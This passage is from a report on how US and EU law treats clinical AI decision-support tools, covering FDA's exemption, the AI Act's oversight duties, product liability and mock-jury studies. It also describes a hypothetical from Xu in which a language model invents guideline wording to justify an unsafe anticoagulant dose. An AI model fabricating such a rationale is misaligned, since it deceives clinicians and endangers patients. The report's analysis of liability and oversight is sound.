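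The employer should also subtract checking time from the search time saved before it claims a saving or adds appointments. It should not set a quota for opened citations, because a hurried doctor can click a link without reading the page. If it cannot spare the 80 minutes, it should tell doctors which kinds of answer they may use without checking, and accept responsibility for that choice.

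## Legal requirements that clinicians can review and override advice

In the United States, developers can sell some clinical decision support software without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to check the basis of each recommendation themselves. The exemption does not depend on whether clinics give them time to do so. European law has no equivalent exemption and treats clinicians' power to override the software as one of several safeguards.

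### The four conditions

US law counts software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from that definition by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not binding, explains how the agency interprets the section and when it is likely to act. Software must meet all four of the section's conditions to avoid device regulation.

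Software fails the condition on inputs if it acquires, processes or analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing. A program may use a single creatinine result or a cardiologist's written finding of atrial fibrillation, but it becomes a device if it analyses the tracing itself to detect the arrhythmia.

To meet the condition on information, the software must display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines. FDA also accepts other sources if someone has independently verified that they are accurate, reliable, supported by evidence and free of material omissions.

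The condition on recommendations requires the software to support a health professional's decision. FDA interprets this as excluding software that issues a specific directive or replaces the professional's judgement. It also excludes software for patients, so software that is exempt when it gives an answer to a doctor can count as a device if the developer offers the same answer to her patient.

The last condition is that the developer must intend the clinician to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient. FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the inputs the software needs, how they built and validated it, and whose data they used. Each output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing or unexpected. In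 one FDA example, about lung disease, the software displays the date of the patient's measurements. Displaying dates would also show the clinician that the weight recorded for the invented patient with atrial fibrillation is a year old.

Developers normally decide for themselves whether their software qualifies. If it does, they do not have to submit evidence to the FDA before selling it, or follow the agency's rules on reporting injuries from devices. The government can bring a type of software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely, but only after giving notice and taking comments.

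### What changed in January 2026

FDA's earlier guidance, issued in September 2022, was stricter. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) is a transcript of it, despite the title. Senator Bill Cassidy complained that the guidance departed from the law Congress had passed, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes of that size.

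| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Fails the condition on recommendations | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk score | Fails the condition on recommendations | Can get the same leniency for long-term risk, but not for a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |
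| Time-critical decision | Fails the conditions on recommendations and review | Fails the condition on review |
| How the software works | Summary of its logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, which may include logic or methods |
| Data and validation results | Developer should describe them | Developer should describe them |

Law firms disagree about how much this matters. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation, because many existing policies remain. The four conditions are the same, but the change on single recommendations helps literature tools most because they often give one answer.

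In 2022, FDA justified its stricter position by citing automation bias, arguing that a clinician is more likely to accept a single recommendation without further thought than to accept the top item in a list. The new guidance drops that argument and links automation bias mainly to urgency. There is little evidence either way, because the radiology experiment that tried both formats was inconclusive. The old rule also perversely allowed a developer with one sensible drug to recommend to improve its legal position by adding a worse one.

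A weakness of the new leniency is that the developer makes the first judgement about whether only one option is appropriate. Software that benefits from the leniency is still legally a device. FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules, and could reverse that decision.

The change on disclosure is easier to defend, because nobody can give a doctor a readable account of every step a large language model took to reach an answer. FDA now asks developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading doctors. But a vendor could describe its general approach as "retrieval followed by a language model", which would not help a doctor understand why the tool relied on ARISTOTLE rather than the cohort studies in advanced kidney disease.

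### Three invented products

Suppose a literature tool recommends apixaban at 5 mg twice daily for the 72-year-old patient and cites ARISTOTLE and the drug label. The tool meets the conditions on inputs and information because it uses text, single test results and published sources. Its single recommendation is harder to justify. Warfarin or no anticoagulant might also be appropriate for her, so FDA's new leniency does not clearly apply. However, FDA also lists as exempt software that recommends a drug in line with its current label, if the clinician can review the basis for the recommendation. The tool's dose does come from the label. The developer would have a stronger case if the tool listed all the reasonable options.

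One of FDA's examples suggests that citations alone may not satisfy the condition on review. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current version, describes a tool that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. FDA treats the tool as a device because the doctor cannot open the full study reports, and because the software does not identify the studies that best match the patient or show the warnings on the drug label. By that standard, a link to the ARISTOTLE abstract would not be enough, and the literature tool would have to direct the doctor to studies of patients with stage 4 kidney disease.

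A second product might search a hospital's records and rank apixaban above warfarin because similar patients bled less on it. FDA gives a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation as an example of an acceptable recommendation. The condition on information is harder to meet, because the records arguably omit something material if nobody recorded why doctors chose each drug. FDA does not object to comparisons with similar patients in general, since the lung-disease tool it treats as exempt makes one and discloses gaps in the data.

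The record tool would also have to let the doctor review its analysis. In another of FDA's examples, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. FDA considers it a device because the doctor can't see which inputs it used, who was in the data, whether the developer validated it on separate cases, or which variables drove the recommendation. A tool that showed only a ranking and a large number of patients would fail the review requirement for similar reasons. To meet it, the tool would need to display much of what Stanford's consultation team used to explain in person.

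When the patient arrives at an emergency department with severe bleeding, the third product analyses her blood pressure, test results and drug list and instructs the doctor to immediately give a drug that reverses apixaban. It is a device under both versions of the guidance, because it issues a directive and the doctor has no time to examine the basis for it. FDA reaches the same conclusion about software that detects probable digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote. This makes sense, because someone should check the software beforehand if the doctor can't check its advice at the bedside.

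### Whether possible review is enough

The exemption depends on what a developer intends and discloses. The developer does not have to show that clinicians open the sources or catch errors when they do. FDA notes only that developers may need to run usability tests in some cases.

In its exempt examples, FDA expects the clinician to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies or guidelines behind the advice. A surgeon with a twelve-minute appointment and a question about anticoagulants may have neither. FDA accepts that a clinician in an emergency cannot review a recommendation properly. A doctor who is running an hour late may be just as unable to read a trial report, but the software remains exempt because her patient's condition isn't urgent.

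The expectation that a doctor will not rely primarily on the tool is also hard to reconcile with why doctors use it. A doctor who asks for a dose because she does not know it cannot form her own judgement until she has read the source. Even reading it may not be enough, since physicians in the CORA experiment often gave up right answers when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

FDA could ask developers for direct evidence that clinicians catch their products' errors. A developer could recruit the clinicians it expects to use the product, plant errors in a sample of answers, and report how many the clinicians catch in the time an ordinary clinic allows. Qazi and colleagues' trial in Pakistan, which inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice, shows that such a test is practical. It would cost far less than a trial of patients' outcomes, though well-rested volunteers would probably catch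 more errors than doctors at the end of a shift.

### The case for the exemption

The main argument for the exemption is that it helps clinicians get answers. In the studies that Del Fiol and colleagues pooled, clinicians left more than half of their questions unanswered, so the alternative to an imperfect answer is often no answer. A long review before sale would raise costs and favour large companies. It might also end the free services that doctors in small practices can use.

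A developer can add a new guideline to a literature tool's library within a day. If the developer needed permission for each significant change, doctors might spend months reading answers based on withdrawn advice. A regulator that tested one version would also learn less about the next.

The argument from professional autonomy is older than AI. Doctors read textbooks, journals and conference slides that the FDA has never approved, and licensing boards trust them to judge what they read. A government agency that decided which summaries of the literature doctors could see would have considerable power over medical opinion.

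These arguments are convincing for a tool that quickly leads the doctor to a source she can read, but weaker for one that reports treatment patterns. She can open a paper and look for its exclusion criteria, but she can't rerun an analysis of several thousand patient records between appointments. A review of the second kind of tool by someone with access to the data and methods would provide a check that she can't.

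### FDA's discussion paper

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but MedTech Dive reports that most did not include generative AI. Developers have traditionally tested device software on a representative sample of its possible inputs and outputs. A doctor can type almost anything into a chat box, and RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes FDA's concern that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI may be too large for this kind of testing.

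The FDA is considering setting requirements according to the clinical significance of what a device does and how autonomously it acts. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of physicians. A product would first undergo benchmark tests outside the clinic, then clinical confirmation that it performs as intended. After release, manufacturers might have to monitor both the product and the general-purpose model it runs on. This would address a gap, because a supplier can update that model and change the product's answers without the hospital noticing.

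None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not even draft guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The agency took comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in mid-November FDA was still considering whether it needed a new framework. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants FDA to keep its current approaches and avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

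Bettelheim also notes that FDA oversees only software that meets the definition of a device. A literature tool that qualifies for the exemption would therefore face neither the competency assessment nor the monitoring, no matter how often doctors ask it about treatment.

### When software is a device in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease, even if a doctor can review the software's advice. In *Snitem*, a 2017 case under the previous device law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a prescribing program was a medical device because it used a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. FDA, by contrast, lists drug interaction alerts among its examples of exempt software.

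EU guidance does not count software that only stores documents or performs a simple search as a medical device. A literature tool falls somewhere between a library search and the prescribing program in *Snitem*. It is close to a library search when a doctor asks what ARISTOTLE found, but much like the prescribing program when she enters a creatinine of 2.3 and asks for the dose. Whether a tool is a device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, which the regulation defines by promotional material as well as the label and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service may therefore make little difference if the company advertises better treatment decisions. The invented record tool and the urgent instruction would almost certainly be devices.

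Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs at least to class IIa, the second-lowest of the main risk classes. It belongs to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death, as a wrong anticoagulant dose could. Before a product in class IIa or above can be sold, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) must assess it, so European patients do not depend on the clinician's review alone.

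### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements that apply across industries. *EU AI Act Key Considerations for the Life Sciences Sector* (2025) discusses how the Act affects AI in medical devices and emergency patient triage, among other uses. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. The Act also lists emergency triage as high-risk.

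The Act requires providers, usually the developers, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Deployers, usually hospitals or clinics, also have duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties go further than the US exemption because they make the employer answerable for the conditions in which clinicians work. A hospital that reprimanded clinicians for overriding the tool could hardly claim that they had authority over it. It is still unclear whether "support" includes six minutes to check a source. The Act also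 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a hospital could formally comply while its doctors missed most of the tool's errors.

Hospitals do not have to meet these duties yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The delay gives developers and notified bodies time to prepare, but in the meantime hospitals are buying tools without a specific legal duty under the Act to organise oversight of them.

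### OpenEvidence's withdrawal

OpenEvidence left the European Union and the United Kingdom in spring 2026. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* credits the news to a 28 April report by HIStalk, a health technology site. A Spanish-language article, *OpenEvidence*, reproduces the notice on the company's website. The company attributes its absence to "mounting regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" and names the AI Act "among other rules". The quoted notice does not specify which duty the company could not meet or whether any regulator had contacted it.

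Avvenire reports that the company cited the AI Act when it left, but the Act was only part of the stated reason and cannot explain the decision alone. Telecare Aware notes that the Act does not apply in the UK, but suggests that British guidance has followed similar lines. The Act's high-risk duties were not yet in force anywhere, while device law was in force in both the EU and the UK. A company unsure whether its product counted as a device would have faced that problem without the AI Act. The postponement in July evidently did not bring the company back, since Avvenire still described it as gone in November.

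Other explanations are possible. The company may have judged that European revenue did not justify the cost of compliance, or hoped that frustrated doctors would press for looser rules. Its notice invited doctors to make their voices heard, according to Telecare Aware. Di Bello and Angioni (2026), in *Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence*, treat the case as a sign of friction between regulation and business, and find no definitive proof that the Act caused it.

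Even if the rules are sound, the withdrawal left European doctors without a tool that searched licensed journals, and some will have turned to general chatbots instead. A general chatbot may fall outside device law if its developer does not intend it for medical use, so strict rules for clinical products can push doctors towards products the rules do not cover. Nobody has measured how often this happens or whether patients are worse off, and studies conflict on which kind of tool gives better answers.

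Before it left, OpenEvidence placed much of the legal risk on its users. Its June 2025 terms of use made them solely responsible for complying with the law where they practised, and allowed the company to limit access in any region. A doctor in Milan could hardly have worked out whether the software needed certification as a medical device, and a contract with her would not have removed any duties European law placed on the manufacturer.

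### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also changes the law on compensation for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including cloud-based AI systems. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A free product can still be covered if a company supplies it as part of its business.

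Suppose the invented patient lives in Belgium and bleeds because a tool misread the kidney-function limits on the drug label. If her doctor should have noticed the mistake when reviewing the advice, she may have a separate claim against the doctor or hospital. The doctor's failure doesn't reduce what the developer owes her, although the developer may seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. The developer also can't use its terms of service to exclude its liability to her.

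The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. A patient could in principle rely on a breach of the AI Act's oversight requirements, but because of the postponement, those requirements will not apply to many products until August 2028.

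A developer's best defence may be that a literature answer is information, which the directive's preamble distinguishes from a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product under the old directive. A tool that summarises ARISTOTLE in general terms looks something like that column, but one that takes a patient's weight and creatinine and returns her dose looks much more like a faulty instrument. In that case, I think the patient would have the better argument.

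The starting date will also cause disputes. Products already on the market stay under the old directive, but a substantial modification counts as a new placement on the market, even if it is a software update. A patient injured in 2027 may have to find out which version of the tool her doctor used and how much it differed from the previous one.

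## How juries and courts judge doctors who used AI

The EU's new liability rules let an injured patient claim against a software developer without proving that anyone was careless. A US patient who sues her doctor for malpractice has to prove carelessness, and if the claim goes to trial, a jury usually decides whether she has done so. Two research groups have tested how mock jurors judge doctors who used AI, and Alabama's highest court has ruled on a death that followed a reassuring software report.

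### What a claimant must prove

A doctor owes a duty of care to anyone she treats, and she breaches it if her care falls below the standard of care. The claimant has to prove the duty, the breach, and that the breach caused the patient harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) notes that German law requires much the same. But German courts rely heavily on an expert the judge appoints, while American jurors have to choose between experts hired by each side.

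Courts traditionally defined the standard of care by what doctors customarily do. Some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Many claims settle before reaching a jury, but both sides negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

Suppose the invented 72-year-old with atrial fibrillation weighed 58 kg when her doctor prescribed 5 mg of apixaban, twice the dose on the US label for a patient like her, and she then had a serious bleed. The label would be strong evidence of a breach. Causation would be harder, because she has to show that the excess dose more likely than not caused this bleed. If the higher dose raised the yearly risk of a major bleed from 3 to 4 per 100 patients, it would account for only one bleed in four:

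(4 − 3) ÷ 4 = 25%

Based on average risks alone, that share is more than half only if the higher dose more than doubles the risk. Sapapsap and colleagues found no significant difference in major bleeding between the two doses. The patient would therefore need evidence about her own case, such as an unusually high level of the drug in her blood when she reached hospital.

### Following or rejecting advice

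The likely legal result depends on whether the doctor followed the AI's advice, whether the advice matched the standard of care, and whether it proved right for the patient. The table treats a doctor who rejects standard advice as giving nonstandard care, and one who rejects nonstandard advice as giving standard care.

| | Advice matched the standard of care | Advice departed from it |
|---|---|---|
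| Doctor follows right advice | No breach, no harm | Possible breach, no harm |
| Doctor follows wrong advice | Harm, but probably no breach | Breach and harm, so probably liable |
| Doctor rejects right advice | Breach and harm, so probably liable | Harm, but probably no breach |
| Doctor rejects wrong advice | Possible breach, no harm | No breach, no harm |

A malpractice claim requires harm, so doctors who follow correct advice or reject incorrect advice have little to fear from a jury. When the patient does come to harm, whether the AI was correct doesn't settle the case. Suppose the tool recommends 5 mg of apixaban whether the patient weighs 64 kg or 58 kg, the doctor prescribes it and the patient bleeds. If she weighed 64 kg, the doctor followed the US label, and a claim over the dose would probably fail even if a lower one would have been better for her. If she weighed 58 kg, the doctor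 exceeded the label dose and would have to explain the breach.

The doctor might instead reject a recommendation of 2.5 mg and give 5 mg. If the patient weighs 58 kg, the doctor has overridden both the label and the tool. If the patient weighs 64 kg, the doctor has followed the label, and the tool may have taken the lower dose from the European guide. The patient's lawyer could still argue that a reasonable doctor would have reconsidered after reading the advice. The rejected recommendation is then evidence against the doctor, but it doesn't define the standard of care.

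*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Xu, 2026) describes a hypothetical 82-year-old patient who meets all three criteria for the lower dose of apixaban. A language model recommends the full dose and makes up guideline wording to justify it. A busy physician approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed. Xu writes that current doctrine holds the physician primarily liable for not checking the citation, but calls this incomplete because the false rationale looked credible. That credibility might reduce the physician's moral blame, but the physician could have caught the mistake from the drug label alone.

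Under these rules, the safest use of AI is to confirm what a doctor would have done anyway, according to legal scholars quoted in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The scholars object that this wastes any tool that can recommend something better.

The standard can also change as more doctors use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* states that using AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. But *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using a tool that has become accurate or standard in their field. Nearly 65 per cent of US doctors reportedly use OpenEvidence, so a lawyer could soon argue that a careful doctor would have used it to look up the kidney-function limits. Even then, a careful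 doctor would not have to accept every answer the tool gives.

### Mock jurors and missed findings

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues studied how an AI finding affects mock jurors. More than 1,300 participants considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One case concerned bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the other concerned lung cancer.

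Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI, some that the AI had missed the abnormality too, and some that the AI had flagged it. Others also learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results for the lung cancer case.

| What participants read | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI | 65.2% |
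| AI also missed the cancer | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with error rate | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the cancer | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, with error rate | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, 72.9 per cent of participants sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the bleed. When participants also learned the AI's error rate, the share fell to 48.8 per cent, which was not significantly different from the result without AI.

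A radiologist who misses something the AI caught can therefore look worse than one who had no AI. But when the AI also missed the cancer, participants blamed the radiologist about as often as when there was no AI.

Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in both cases, though much less in the cancer case when the AI had flagged the abnormality. When an AI flags an abnormality, the relevant error rate is the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are false alarms. In the brain bleed case it was 50 per cent, so each flag had an even chance of being right. That is a strong reason to look again before ruling out a bleed, so the figure may have reassured participants more than it should have.

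In 2026 the group tested whether the radiologist's workflow also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make a bleed much worse. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he interpreted it first without the AI and then again with it.

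Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 per cent of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist did one reading, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist did two. If the groups were equal in size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times, so participants seem to have given him credit for forming his own view. But in Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who formed a view first were no more accurate. A hospital could adopt double reading, pay for the extra time and become easier to defend in court, but still miss as many bleeds.

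### Mock jurors and treatment advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer studied a choice of treatment, which is closer to what literature tools advise on. In March 2020, they asked US adults about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and kept 1,356 responses after excluding people for failed comprehension checks or other problems. An AI tool recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with a higher rating suggesting a lower risk of liability.

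Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults. They also tested German adults and 248 German physicians, because physicians serve as the court-appointed experts in German cases.

| Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | Standard | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | Nonstandard | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
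| Rejected nonstandard advice | Standard | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Rejected standard advice | Nonstandard | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

In 2020, participants considered it more reasonable for a doctor to give five times the standard dose on the AI's advice than to reject that advice and give the standard dose. If they had looked only at the standard of care, they would have rated both doctors who gave the standard dose above both who did not. By 2023, the difference between the two doctors whom the AI advised to give the higher dose was small enough to be due to chance. Every group gave its lowest average rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose. German adults were the least affected by the AI's advice, with average ratings between 4.7 and 5.2.

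These results suggest that jurors would give AI advice some weight of its own, which the table of four situations does not account for. The standard of care protects a doctor who rejects nonstandard advice less than legal scholars had expected. Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting such advice as statistically equivalent, but their test ruled out only a medium or larger difference.

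Among US adults, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings narrowed from 1.9 points to 0.7 in three years. People may have become less impressed by AI, although the question's wording also differed slightly in the second study. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein warns that perceptions of AI are changing quickly. Neither treatment experiment included a doctor without AI, so they can't show whether consulting an AI tool raises or lowers the risk of liability.

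### From scans to evidence summaries

A missed finding on a scan is unusually easy to hold against a doctor, and hindsight makes it look more obvious than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a specialist who missed it.

Jurors can't see a mistake in an evidence summary in the same way. If the patient with atrial fibrillation bleeds, her lawyer can show them the tool's answer, but two experts may disagree about whether ARISTOTLE applied to her. Jurors might defer to the tool because they can't judge the evidence themselves, or they might accept that the doctor faced a difficult choice. Participants in the treatment experiments mostly considered the doctor's decision reasonable even though it had harmed the patient, while most of those in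 Bernstein's lung cancer case sided with the plaintiff. This comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions.

The closest match to a flagged scan is a specific warning that the doctor ignores, for example that 5 mg exceeds the label dose for a 58 kg patient. Jurors can check that with simple arithmetic, so they would probably blame the doctor more than if she had received no warning. A general summary that lists three reasonable options is much less like a flagged scan.

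In the treatment experiments, the doctor's hospital routinely used an invented tool called Oncology-AI, and Tobia and colleagues told participants that it had regulatory approval. Many literature tools have had no FDA review, and some doctors use them without their employer's involvement. Jurors might therefore be less critical of a doctor who ignored such a tool, and less sympathetic to one who relied on it.

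Error rates would also be harder to present for a literature tool than for a radiology tool. A radiology department can count false alarms because each scan eventually gets a diagnosis, but a literature tool has no single error rate, and its accuracy may differ between questions about drug doses and questions about rare diseases. Telling jurors that a tool answers 90 per cent of examination questions correctly would give them little help in judging its answer about apixaban in advanced kidney disease.

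All these experiments also simplify trials. Real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together, whereas the participants judged short descriptions individually, so the experiments are better evidence of which facts affect blame than of how often doctors would lose in court.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

In May 2023 the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (SC-2022-0847, available on Justia), a wrongful-death case that involved a heart-screening program. The software compared test results with set protocols and did not resemble a modern language model, but the opinion shows how a court may divide responsibility between a developer and doctors.

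In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic run by Isaac Health, a practice owned by two family doctors. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Isaac Health licensed its screening program from a company called HeartWise. The program offered up to 31 tests, including an ultrasound limited to one chamber of the heart.

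Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into the software, which classed each result as normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report. One of the clinic's owners read it, and a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson in September. His mother testified that the nurse practitioner in effect gave him a clean bill of health. Sampson collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy found that he had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, which had caused a fatal heart rhythm.

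His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling that HeartWise was not liable for negligence, partly because of its licence agreement, under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court held that interpreting the scans, diagnosing heart disease and deciding on a referral were the doctors' job.

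The court gave several reasons for ruling in HeartWise's favour besides the licence term that Bettelheim's Axios article credits. It accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols, but Alicia Sampson neither claimed nor had evidence that it failed at either. Her cardiology expert declined to criticise the company. He said the program was built for people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have used it to screen a man of 29. The mistake he described resembles applying ARISTOTLE's results to a patient whom the trial excluded. Sampson's negligence claims also concerned medical care, and she conceded that Alabama's medical liability statute did not cover HeartWise.

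The court revived her fraud claim against HeartWise over the company's website. Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about the program from his sister, but his mother testified that the family had also looked at the website together. The majority decided that a jury could find he had relied on it. A software company's advertising can therefore expose it to a claim even when its contract leaves medical decisions to doctors. A patient harmed by a literature tool would find it harder to use this argument, because companies usually advertise these tools to doctors and the patient may never have heard of the product.

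The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, because they had never asked the trial court to dismiss them. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the doctors were negligent, so the case is weak support for the idea that a doctor is always liable for what software misses. It suggests that a claimant who blames a developer should identify a specific fault in the software, such as a misread dosing table, and support the allegation with expert evidence.

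### Newer claims and rulings

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer's duty is to warn the doctor, who then advises the patient. In *Himes v. Somatics*, a 2024 medical device case that did not involve AI, the California Supreme Court kept this doctrine but made it easier to prove that a missing warning caused harm, Xu reports. A patient can succeed by showing that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. If courts applied this rule to AI, a vendor that hid a known problem with kidney doses might be liable even if the doctor would still have recommended the drug.

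Xu argues the doctrine suits generative AI poorly because it assumes the doctor understands the product's risks well enough to judge them. That objection is stronger when the AI gives an unexplained ranking drawn from patient records than when it gives a dose the doctor can check against a label.

In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, and the medical regulator has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol for both reports. The reports show that disputes have begun, but they don't show how courts will resolve them. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The only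 medical case in Bettelheim's article is the Alabama one, in which the developer defeated the negligence claim.

### Pressure to defer, over-test or keep quiet

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they choose care mainly to avoid blame. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52 per cent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. AI adds another worry, because a patient's lawyer may be able to show that the AI had shown the doctor the right answer.

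The mock-jury results give doctors a reason to defer to the AI, especially when it recommends standard care. But they compare doctors only after a patient has come to harm, and a doctor's risk of liability also depends on how likely that harm is:

risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of liability if harm occurs

Suppose a doctor thinks the AI is wrong. If she follows its advice, the patient has a 10 per cent chance of harm, and a jury would hold her liable for that harm 30 per cent of the time. If she rejects the advice, the chance of harm falls to 2 per cent, but a jury would hold her liable for it 60 per cent of the time. Her overall risk of liability is therefore 3 per cent if she follows the advice and 1.2 per cent if she rejects it. Tobia and colleagues also point out that a large enough risk of harm should outweigh the legal advantage of accepting advice. A doctor who is confident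 that the AI has recommended a dangerous dose may therefore increase her own risk of liability, as well as the risk to the patient, by following the recommendation.

Fear of a lawsuit is more likely to change what a doctor does when she is unsure and an extra test looks harmless. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about their legal position if their own assessment conflicted with an AI recommendation, such as a suicide-risk flag. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients for a possible clot in the lung, and five have one. A doctor who could safely rule out 60 by examining them might still scan all 100, because one missed clot could end up in court. The 60 unnecessary scans would expose patients to radiation and incidental findings, but nobody would sue her for ordering them, so a jury would only see a case where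 she had dismissed a correct flag.

Leaving an AI tool's advice out of the record is a poor defence for a doctor who rejected it, because jurors may still learn of it. Vendors keep logs of queries, and lawyers may be able to obtain them and match the time of a question to an appointment. Some hospitals also keep permanent copies of AI findings with the scans, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If the advice surfaces, the doctor will have to reconstruct her reasons from memory, and jurors may suspect that she hid it. Without a record, colleagues who take over the patient's care also lose the chance to notice errors in the advice, such as the use of an old weight for the patient.

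The American Medical Association's proposed protection for doctors could ease some of this pressure, but they would still have to explain their decisions.

### What to write down

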